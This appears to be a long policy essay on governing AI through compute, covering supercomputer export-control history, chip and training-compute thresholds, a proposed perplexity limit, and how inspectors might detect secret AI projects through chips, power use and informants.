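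The government was slow to update its limits. In 1993 it aimed for a limit of 2,000 MTOPS but had to negotiate with Japan and settled for 1,500. According to Goodman and colleagues, officials tended to put off each review until industry put them under heavy pressure. Companies therefore spent years under limits known to be out of date.

### The test of 1995

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace this bargaining with a method. They identified three premises behind the controls: that some problems that matter greatly to national security can only be solved properly on very fast computers, that some hostile countries have the scientific and military means to work on such problems, and that fast computers have features that make them controllable.

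They derived two bounds from these premises. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computers a hostile country can get despite controls, because it builds them itself or because they are on sale everywhere. Small, cheap machines are hard to control, particularly if many companies sell them and the owner can add processors later. The upper bound is the speed needed for the least demanding military use that requires more than the lower bound. A sensible limit falls between the two. A lower limit burdens companies without stopping anyone, and a higher one lets through machines that are good enough for that military use.

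In mid-1995, one estimate put the lower bound for a workable limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). One group of uses in military research and development began at about 7,000, and a group of uses in military operations, such as detailed weather forecasts and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. This left a little room for a limit. But the lower bound was expected to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put the research uses beyond the government's control within about two years and the operational ones soon after.

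A higher limit could still do some good, because more demanding uses would remain. But Goodman and colleagues suspected most military uses of fast computers were already possible on machines nobody could control, or would be by 2000. The 1995 lower bound amounts to 4 or 5 billion operations per second, roughly the speed Berglas gives for an ordinary personal computer in 2008.

The figures are less reliable than they look. The researchers had about three months and relied on interviews, company data and a Defense Department database of some 700 uses, which they found less precise and less consistent than they wanted. They also gave little attention to networks of ordinary computers, although they warned that these would be a growing problem because a single speed rating describes them badly. They were right to warn of this, and a later Congressional Research Service report, *High Performance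 Computers and Export Control Policy*, counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with another measure.

Clinton's decision to relax the controls in October 1995 rested largely on *Building on the Basics*. The study recommended a review at least every twelve months, but the follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, did not appear until 1998. It tested the same three premises again.

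Despite these problems, Goodman and colleagues thought the supercomputer controls had worked better during the Cold War than anyone could reasonably have expected, with few known cases of hostile countries secretly acquiring Western machines. The controls worked while a handful of companies made very large computers for a handful of customers, but stopped working well when similar power became available in mass-market products.

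### Applying the test to AI

For AI, the lower bound is the most training compute a developer can use without any government being able to prevent it. The upper bound is the least compute needed to build a dangerous system. A threshold is useful only while the upper bound is higher than the lower bound.

Under the supercomputer controls, only the lower bound moved much, because the machines on general sale got faster while the calculations needed to design an aircraft or a warhead changed slowly. With AI, the two bounds move towards each other. Better chips raise the lower bound, and better methods bring down the upper bound by reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

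Under Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s, an unmonitored cluster running at half its top speed could do about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ operations today, 200 times as many. If methods improve sixfold each year, the gap closes in about three years. If the chips allowed without monitoring also get 40 per cent faster each year, it closes in two and a half. If methods improve only threefold each year and chips get no faster, the gap lasts almost five years. Methods might improve more slowly under a treaty that also restricted large computers, so the gap would probably last longer than these estimates.

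The figure of 10²⁶ in this example is invented, which is the test's main weakness when applied to AI. Goodman and colleagues could ask engineers what computers they needed, because the uses already existed. No such list of uses exists for AI, because researchers usually find out what a model can do after they have trained it. They also do not know how much less compute would have been enough.

Trained models also differ from supercomputers because they are files that can be copied. A country that wanted to use a supercomputer had to get hold of one, and the seller had to ship it. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with a few dozen good chips can run it, however high the threshold that applied to its training.

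### Limits on the chip

The US chip controls of October 2022 brought back a speed limit much like the old one. They covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. NVIDIA's A100, the chip before the H100, does 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just above the limit. Its data rate was exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

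The rule restricted only chips that exceeded the limits on both calculation speed and data exchange, so NVIDIA needed to reduce only one of them. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the H100, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on about two thousand H800s.

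In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about data rates. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, so that companies could not avoid the rule by selling several small chips instead of one large one. NVIDIA then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have needed a licence. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at calculation but had faster memory, which suited it to running trained models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too.

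Supercomputer makers had complained that the law covered machines they were already selling. AI chip makers instead design new chips to fit under the limit. A limit based on one or two measurements encourages this, because engineers can slightly reduce whatever the rule measures and keep the rest of the chip's performance.

The American limit of 4,800 TPP looks poor by the standard of 1995, because China can already make its own chips well above it. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,000. But Goodman and colleagues were concerned with uses that needed only one machine. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a country that can make good chips only in small numbers still gains a lot from buying more. A lower bound for AI therefore has to take into account how many chips a country can get as well as how fast each one is. The American limit covers only the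 speed of a single chip, and the officials who decide on licences have to judge quantity.

The limits have begun to rise again too, though for a different reason, which is that the American government changed its mind about which chips it would allow to be sold to China. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 allowed officials to consider sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, if their memory was not too fast. The rule covered NVIDIA's H200, which scores about 15,800, even though China had not caught up with that chip.

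### Limits on the training run

The 2023 executive order applied to training instead. Its threshold was about five times the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, so it would first affect the next generation of models. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second, about the speed of 50,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

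The European Union's AI Act uses a lower figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. However, a developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. This second power is meant for models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose training took about a third of the threshold.

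California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report on each new model they train above that threshold and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold.

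| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export rules | Speed of a chip | TPP of 4,800, lower for dense chips | In this form since 2023, with later changes |
| US executive order | Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | 10²⁵ operations | Has applied to these models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | Took effect in January 2026 |
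| New York's RAISE Act | Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

At the federal level, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

All of these laws impose duties on developers of large models, but none forbids training one, so a badly placed threshold does less harm than it would in a treaty that banned training. If the threshold is too low, some companies write unnecessary reports. If it is too high, the public learns too little about a dangerous model, but under a ban the same error would let a developer build a model the ban was meant to prevent.

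Lawmakers have also learned from the supercomputer years, or at least concluded for themselves, that thresholds need revising. The Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and from 2027 a California agency must advise every year on whether the state's definitions still make sense. Whether thresholds should go up or down is less clear. As computers get cheaper, a fixed figure covers more and more companies, which is a reason to raise it, as happened with supercomputers. But better methods also let dangerous models fall below it, so there is a case for lowering it too. There may be no figure that covers every dangerous model and only the few leading developers.

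### Kaplan's figures

In December 2026 Anthropic gave the strongest evidence so far that models are falling below these thresholds. The company said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the statement in an essay and that his fellow founder Sam McCandlish made it the same day. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the essay as saying that many of these models used "considerably less". The operation count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for doing them well.

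Most of the Claude models of 2026 are therefore not frontier models under California's definition. Anthropic is still subject to the law if even one of its models exceeded the threshold, and a commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that the word "most" does not rule out that the largest ones did. But the duty to publish a report on each new model would not apply to the smaller ones, even those that were among the best in the world when they came out.

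The European threshold still covers any model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, which a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss. This advantage may not last long. If methods improve sixfold a year, they would offset the tenfold difference in about fifteen months.

In a note that the programmer Simon Willison published on his blog in March 2025 (Willison, 2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. The company's models improved greatly over the following 21 months, but most of them stayed below that threshold.

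Outsiders had also overestimated the compute. The same commenter had guessed that one group of Claude models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thinks several of them took fewer than 10²⁶. A regulator would have had the same difficulty, because the formula requires the number of weights and the number of tokens, which most companies keep secret. The authorities therefore largely depend on the developer to say whether a model exceeds the threshold.

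backslashN thought the news was very bad for any international agreement that relies on measuring compute. The commenter replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, and guessed that Anthropic's most capable released models would still take about 10²⁶ operations even with the best methods of 2026. This is again a question about the upper bound, which nobody outside the leading companies can answer with much confidence. Kaplan's figures show that 10²⁶ no longer separates leading models from the rest. A lower figure might, but it would cover many more developers and need frequent changes.

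### A limit on how well a model predicts

If compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, a government or a group of companies could limit ability directly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to do this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that developers should compare models by their perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

To calculate it, a developer takes a text that the model has never seen and records the probability that the model gave to each token before reading it. If the text has N tokens and the model gave them the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

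log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had to choose each time between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

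Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He expects major new abilities when models reach a value between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Companies would agree on "common limits", based partly on perplexity, and commit not to pass a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. They would then set the next limit.

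A perplexity limit fixes the worst defect of a compute threshold. A developer who finds a training method that is six times as efficient can train a much better model under the same compute threshold, but that model will have a lower perplexity and so reach a perplexity limit sooner. Perplexity also shows sudden changes in the pace of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.90 to 0.70 would take about nine years at the earlier pace and fifteen months at the new one.

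In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures in return, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. His main objection was that perplexity misses everything a model learns after pretraining. He showed this using OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests. The figures are as Faisal reports them.

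| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but reinforcement learning made o3 far more capable. A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the better model. Three generations of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical log-perplexity, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. A compute threshold works better if it counts all training compute, as California's does, because that includes the compute used for reinforcement learning.

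Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily cheat. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports his argument that a company could adjust its training so that the model predicts text a little worse without becoming any less able, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. He adds that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning contributed to some recent incidents with its models.

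Measuring log-perplexity per token also makes it hard to compare companies' models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. The model then makes more predictions, but each one is easier. Suppose the sum in the formula comes to 900 for some passage. The log-perplexity is 0.90 if one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, but 0.69 if another divides it into 1,300. The second figure is in the range that worries Pachocki, although both models predict the passage equally well. Companies could fix this by dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens and testing all models on the same text. The text would have to stay secret, since a model that had trained on it would score too well.

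The objection about reinforcement learning is the most damaging, because it concerns perplexity itself rather than how people calculate it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training, so a perplexity limit set in 2023 would have missed it.

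Kaplan would keep perplexity as one measure among several. He would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures give a more complete picture, but they bring back some of the vagueness that people chose compute to avoid. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say whether a rise of ten points means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. A simple limit only needs more dangerous models to score higher than less dangerous ones, but companies that want to control the pace of progress need to know how large each step is.

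A developer knows how much compute a training run will take before it starts, but perplexity and capability scores can be measured only once there is a model to test. The developer may be well into the run before it knows how good the model will be. Testing also requires access to the model. Companies that have agreed to a limit may let auditors in, but if a developer hides its model, governments have to rely on what they can observe from outside, such as chips and electricity.

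## Whether a secret AI project could be detected

Detectability is the chance that outsiders notice a project in time to act. To detect an AI project, they have to find the building, learn what chips are in it and learn what those chips compute. They can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Satellites can photograph the Colossus 2 data centre whenever the sky is clear, but the pictures do not show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

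An analysis of AI agreements published on War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, adds practical concerns: who has to reveal the evidence, what else they give away by doing so, and whether detection comes soon enough to be useful. Most early writers did not consider these questions. They thought the search would fail at the start, because AI research would not need a recognisable building.

### Research that fits in a garage

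The law professor John McGinnis wrote in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that "artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage." Most groups other than states lack the infrastructure and money to build a nuclear bomb, but AI researchers worked at institutions no richer than colleges. A bomb also uses relatively few technologies, whereas there were many possible routes to human-level AI, so an inspector would hardly know what to look for. McGinnis thought international institutions could not verify even a ban on nuclear weapons, so he called verifying a treaty to give up AI a "nonstarter". He also doubted that a government could enforce such a ban on its own residents.

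He did not want a ban anyway and preferred that the US government fund research into friendly AI. But in a qualification that later proved important, he limited his claim about enforcement to "current levels of technology".

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the economist James Miller argued in 2012 that secret AGI programmes would be so easy to run that most nations might break a treaty against them, even though all of them would gain from avoiding a race. Even a government that was not especially dishonest might break the treaty if it suspected that its rivals were cheating and knew it had no way to find out.

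Carl Shulman, then at the institute that later became MIRI, and Stuart Armstrong agreed that verification would be very hard, but thought governments had more reason to attempt it than with nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that one more nuclear power does not put every other country in overwhelming danger, because deterrence is fairly stable, but that an AI able to rapidly design better successors would endanger everyone, either by accident or by giving one country military dominance. Yet a project to build one would need only skilled researchers and computing hardware, so verification would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout every member country. Late detection would also be much less useful than with a nuclear bomb, because a government that already had such an AI might be strong enough to withstand other countries' sanctions.

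Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) gives the fullest account of the regulator's difficulties. AI research can be discreet, since it needs little visible infrastructure, and diffuse, since people far apart can work on the same component. It can also be discrete, meaning that separate groups can build the parts of a system without any plan to combine them, and opaque, because outsiders may be unable to work out how the finished system operates.

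Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that anyone can help write. By April 2015 its contributors had made more than 18,000 changes. On one day that month, nine people made nineteen changes, and those who gave a location were in Switzerland, France, the United States and India. A regulator could hardly tell who was building this software or where they were.

The example shows how easily scattered people can write AI software together, but not that they could train a powerful model with it, because code is much easier to share over the internet than a large cluster is.

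### The argument from cost

In a short reply to the majority view, Sotala and Yampolskiy granted that AGI would need much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons, but pointed out that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. They offered no figures, but their point has held up better than the idea that someone could build AGI in a garage.

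Scherer had doubts about his own argument too. Google had bought more than a dozen AI and robotics companies in two years, including the AI company DeepMind, for which it paid $500 million in January 2014. If the trend continued, the most important advances would come from large companies that any regulator could identify. He thought this especially likely if computing power proved crucial, because then only governments and large corporations might be able to build human-level AI for many years. He put the brain's speed at 10¹⁸ operations per second, which by his figures was about 30 times the speed of the best supercomputer of 2015 and 20 million times that of an ordinary laptop.

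Another reason to doubt that a project could stay secret was that government surveillance might improve. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* predicts that governments will probably take over AI development from private companies. Private developers could avoid this by staying underground, but they are less likely to succeed as surveillance improves. That may be reassuring about AI, but it depends on governments knowing a great deal about everyone.

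### Watching people instead of machines

If a dangerous project could be run in any garage, a government that wants to prevent it has to watch people. Several writers who took the danger seriously drew far-reaching conclusions from this reasoning.

Some writers had argued that competition between countries would defeat any attempt to regulate AI, citing failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), one of the first papers on the question, examined how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he thought AI was so destabilising that leaders might cooperate more than usual. He also thought early AI systems could help governments enforce an agreement by analysing data from mass surveillance and wiretapping.

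A year later, his *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) described AI inspectors in more detail. In its scenario, two countries that distrust each other set up joint teams of brain emulations, with copies loyal to each side. The teams watch every citizen of both countries for violations. They run inside a program that protects them from tampering and whose code anyone can read. They can send only short, public messages, which leave little room for hidden ones, and every member can raise the alarm independently. The operators regularly restore each team to an earlier saved state, so that it forgets what it has seen.

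Shulman's inspectors could go anywhere because they would take no secrets home. This was a clever answer to an old problem in arms control. An inspector who checks that a base has no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes this problem as a trade-off between transparency and security, and warns that the harm to a country's security can outweigh the benefit of a deal.

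The scheme protects governments from each other much better than it protects citizens from governments. Shulman recognised that there might be one loyal copy for every resident, and that a state could use them to uphold a liberal constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Limiting the inspectors' messages does little to protect citizens if the people who define a violation can later include political dissent.

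In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny...?* (2012), Ben Goertzel suggested giving the job to a single AI, somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a large force of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies until people understood them better, and would hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Sotala and Yampolskiy call it the "AGI Nanny". People would live under permanent observation by an AI they could not vote out. Goertzel wanted it to avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose, but that does not protect minorities. Its builders would also have to know how to make a safe AGI, which is the problem the delay was meant to give them time to solve.

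Bostrom considered the most literal form of mass surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He was concerned about any future technology that would let a small group destroy civilisation with cheap, common materials, such as a hypothetical nuclear bomb that people could make at home. He argued that if such a technology existed, governments might need to be able to stop almost anyone at short notice. He described a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He did not recommend building this system at once, and warned that it would create a risk of tyranny even if its builders meant well.

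Sotala and Yampolskiy thought it unlikely that people would accept a far-reaching surveillance network because of AGI alone. They cited the philosopher Mark Walker, who argued that people would sabotage a system that invaded their privacy too much. He suggested that cameras could automatically remove private details and transmit only signs of danger, such as pictures of bombs. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered this impossible to do well, because researchers had repeatedly identified people from supposedly anonymous data. They also mentioned proposals for citizens to record the authorities in return. That might discourage some abuses by the police, but it would not protect the privacy of people who want to be left alone.

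All these proposals would mean an enormous loss of liberty because they are based on the assumption that hardware would give investigators too little evidence. But if a dangerous system needs thousands of rare chips, governments can monitor the chips and leave most people alone.

### Why hardware became easier to watch

The majority was wrong about how people would build AI, and few others had foreseen how they would. McGinnis expected the hardware for human-level AI to arrive between 2025 and 2030, but, like Berglas, he treated the research itself as a matter of ideas and software. With deep learning, running the largest experiments became part of the research. Once developers found that bigger training runs gave better models, those who wanted to lead needed buildings full of chips.

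Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other things AI developers need:

- Detectability: large-scale AI work often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity.
- Excludability: chips are physical objects, so their owner or a government can keep people from using them. It is much harder to do this with data, algorithms or trained models.
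- Quantifiability: people can measure, report and verify amounts of computing power.
- A concentrated supply chain: a few companies dominate the design of the chips, their manufacture and the machines needed to make them.

Ideas have none of these properties, which is why McGinnis and Berglas both despaired of controlling them. The properties of compute also make each other more useful. Because so few companies make the best chips, the companies' records can show roughly how many exist. Smugglers have moved some of these chips out of sight, but inspectors could compare the total with the chips they find in known data centres and estimate how many are missing, even without knowing where they are.

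Inspectors would have to count chips very carefully to detect a secret AI project. Suppose the world had 10 million chips as fast as an H100 and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them. The missing 100,000 chips, running at half their top speed, could do almost 9 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, well over the American thresholds of 10²⁶. To rule out even one run of 10²⁶ operations on missing chips in that time, inspectors would need to account for about 99.9 per cent of the world's chips.

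Sastry and colleagues deliberately wrote of "large-scale" AI. They recommend leaving small amounts of AI compute alone, partly to protect privacy, but recognise that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute.

### How much electricity a training run needs

A project's electricity use gives a rough idea of how visible the project is. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the operator needs cooling equipment as well as a power supply.

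An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling doubles this to about 1.4 kilowatts. At half its top speed, the chip does 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.6 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 11,600 chips and 16 megawatts, about the average consumption of 13,000 American homes.

The fab that Branwen described in *Slowing Moore’s Law* drew 55 to 65 megawatts. The table uses 60.

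| Training compute | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Electric power | Compared with the fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 116 | 0.16 megawatts | 1/370 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1,160 | 1.6 megawatts | 1/37 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 11,600 | 16 megawatts | about a quarter |
| 10²⁷ operations | 116,000 | 160 megawatts | nearly three times |

It is optimistic to assume that the chips run at half their top speed, so a real run would probably need more chips than this. Newer chips, however, need less power for the same amount of computing. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 needs only about 0.7 kilowatts for the computing power of one H100.

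The computers in Colossus 2 can draw 946 megawatts, as much as 15 to 17 of the fabs Branwen described. No one could keep a site of that size secret for long. But by the same calculation, the H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 drew about 3 megawatts, a twentieth of what one of those fabs used and less than many ordinary data centres draw.

The largest AI sites are much easier to find than the fabs Branwen had in mind, but a cluster that can train a very good model may be much harder to find. This is because companies build sites like Colossus 2 for much more than one training run, including experiments and serving customers. A secret project could do without customers, but it would still need to experiment. If its owners wanted to run hundreds of thousands of copies of the finished AI, they would need a large site.

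Epoch AI already finds and measures large data centres from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. It estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in the images. An intelligence agency should be able to do better. However, Epoch AI's success is only weak evidence that a secret project could be detected, because the owners of these sites don't try to hide them and often boast about their size.

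### What inspectors have found before

Governments have been searching for secret nuclear sites for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) describes how they do it. Countries declare where their nuclear material is and how much they have. International inspectors check the declarations by measuring the material, comparing the layout of buildings with the plans and keeping the sites under surveillance. To find undeclared sites, inspectors have limited information of their own and rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites.

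The record of detecting secret nuclear programmes is mixed. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a large weapons programme elsewhere. Syria began building a reactor in about 2001, and Israel bombed it in 2007, shortly before it was due to start. Western leaders revealed Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, more than two years before it enriched any uranium. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and did not admit it until 1993, although other countries had long suspected a programme. This record leaves out any site that nobody has discovered, so it probably makes detection look easier than it is.

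Nuclear projects also take years, which gives investigators time to notice a mistake or recruit a source. AI projects can move much faster. Elon Musk's xAI says it built the first Colossus, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days. If a training run then took another 100 days, the whole project would last just over seven months. A search as slow as the one that found Syria's reactor would finish years too late. Late detection is a bigger problem if Shulman and Armstrong are right that a successful violator might be able to ignore any punishment.

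False alarms are another problem, because the world has far more innocent data centres than uranium enrichment plants. Suppose that one of 10,000 large data centres is secretly training a forbidden model, and that a satellite survey has a 90 per cent chance of flagging it but also flags 1 per cent of the innocent sites. Investigators would have about a hundred suspects, each with a less than 1 per cent chance of being guilty. If they had a second, independent source that was equally accurate, and considered only sites that both had flagged, they would have about one innocent suspect left and an 81 per cent chance of having the guilty one. The numbers are invented, but they show why an independent source, such as a tip from an employee, can be more useful than better satellite pictures.

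Secrets often get out through people. Shulman and Armstrong recall that information from spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union test a bomb in 1949. That project employed about 130,000 people. A secret AI project would need far fewer, so there would be fewer people who could be recruited as spies or might decide to talk.

### What the chips are computing

Investigators who know where all the chips are may still not know what they are used for. This is a bigger problem with AI than with missiles. In one of the best-known inspections of the Cold War, thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts that the inspectors watched every truck leaving the gate to make sure none carried the SS-20, a missile that the two countries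 had banned. Missiles are large, so the inspectors had a good chance of noticing one.

Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could count chips as they arrived. They could not check for trained models going out, because a model is a file and need not pass through the gate. They also could not tell from the number of chips whether the operator was using them for training or inference. They would need some access to the computers themselves, which could expose a company's methods or its customers' data. Chips built to record their own use might reduce this problem.

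*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and four co-authors, examines how countries could check compliance with AI agreements without exposing confidential information. The study draws on earlier research and interviews with experts, and covers AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It identifies six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

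Several methods are much better than one if they are independent. If each of the six missed half of all violations, together they would miss only one in 64. But a government that controls both the building and the people who work there might defeat several methods at once, so the real share missed would be higher. Baker and his co-authors also warn that many of the technologies still have to be built or thoroughly tested, and that the monitoring would need safeguards against abuse.

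It is even harder to judge an AI system's capabilities from outside. The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 released radioactive material, which American and British weather aircraft caught in paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, a rival's progress in AI is harder to measure, as the surprise over DeepSeek's cheap and efficient models showed. People underestimated DeepSeek even though it was a known company that published its models. A government could therefore find a secret project's building, make a good estimate of its chips and still be badly wrong about what its AI could do.

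### Where detection stops working

A secret AI project is harder to detect if it needs less compute. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow unmonitored clusters of no more than 16 H100s, which draw about 22 kilowatts, or about as much as 18 American homes. Satellites and electricity records would be almost useless for finding a cluster slightly over that limit, so governments would have to rely on sales records, inspections and informants. A limit of 100,000 chips would be much easier to enforce, but it would allow much more capable AI.

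Developers can also divide a training run among several sites, as Google openly did with its largest Gemini model in 2023. The run still uses about as many chips and as much electricity, or more, so records of chip sales remain useful. But each site is smaller and stands out less, and investigators have to work out that the sites belong to the same project.

Inference is probably the hardest case, because thousands of companies do it as part of their normal business. A cluster running a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one serving an ordinary chatbot. Monitoring customers' requests closely enough to tell the difference would revive many of the objections to mass surveillance, even if the government watched only data centres.

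All these limits become more serious as methods improve. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ operations today. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, the power needed to train it in 100 days would fall from 16 megawatts to 2.7 after one year and about 0.45 after two. After four years, nine H100s drawing 12 or 13 kilowatts in total would be enough, and they would fit in McGinnis's garage. Progress might be slower if governments also limited the largest computers, but even at a threefold yearly improvement, the power would fall below 1 megawatt within three years.

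## Licences to buy or rent computing power

A licence is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Officials decide who gets it and can withdraw it from anyone who breaks its conditions. Licensing works as a ban if officials refuse every application, and does little more than a register of who has what if they grant every one.

A government can require a licence to own chips or to use them. Customs officers can look for chips being delivered to a buyer, but someone who rents computing power only sends programs and data to another company's data centre and gets the results back over the internet. When the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China in 2022, it put almost no restrictions on renting computing power.

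Officials had faced both problems during the Cold War, when they licensed sales of powerful computers and set rules for who could use them and who had to monitor their use.

### Computers sold with supervisors

In 1974 the White House let American companies sell communist countries faster computers than before, provided the companies supervised the machines afterwards. The decision is in a file from the Intelligence Community Staff's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976). Buyers had to promise peaceful use and give the seller's Western staff free access. The seller had to visit every month, check that the computer was still in the agreed place and doing the agreed work, and report to its government. Officials decided on still faster machines case by case.

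IBM, for example, planned to sell two large computers to Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency, for hotel and transport bookings. In *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth*, the defence official Ellsworth (1975) passed on a task force's proposals for supervising the computers. The task force worried that the Soviet Union would use spare capacity for military calculations. It wanted IBM staff to stay at Intourist for at least three years, with access to the computers at all times. Every month Intourist would account for each computer's time under thirteen headings, including maintenance and idling, and an IBM representative would countersign the report. If officials suspected serious misuse, they could make IBM withdraw its staff and stop supplying spare parts.

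The task force also considered having IBM disable the computers' floating-point arithmetic (the kind of operation that FLOP counts), which weapons design needs. The change would have cost about $50,000, but Soviet engineers could easily have reversed it.

According to the task force, supervision could be reasonably effective against large-scale military use. It could not stop the KGB, the Soviet secret police, from using the booking system to track travellers, because the tracking would run alongside genuine bookings. Anyone supervising an AI data centre would have the same difficulty with a harmful use that looks like a permitted one.

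The task force warned that safeguards are no guarantee, and that relying on them at more sites makes it more likely that a serious misuse will go unnoticed somewhere. If the chance is 2 per cent at each site, the chance of at least one such failure is 18 per cent with ten sites and 87 per cent with a hundred. Ellsworth had serious doubts about approving the sale.

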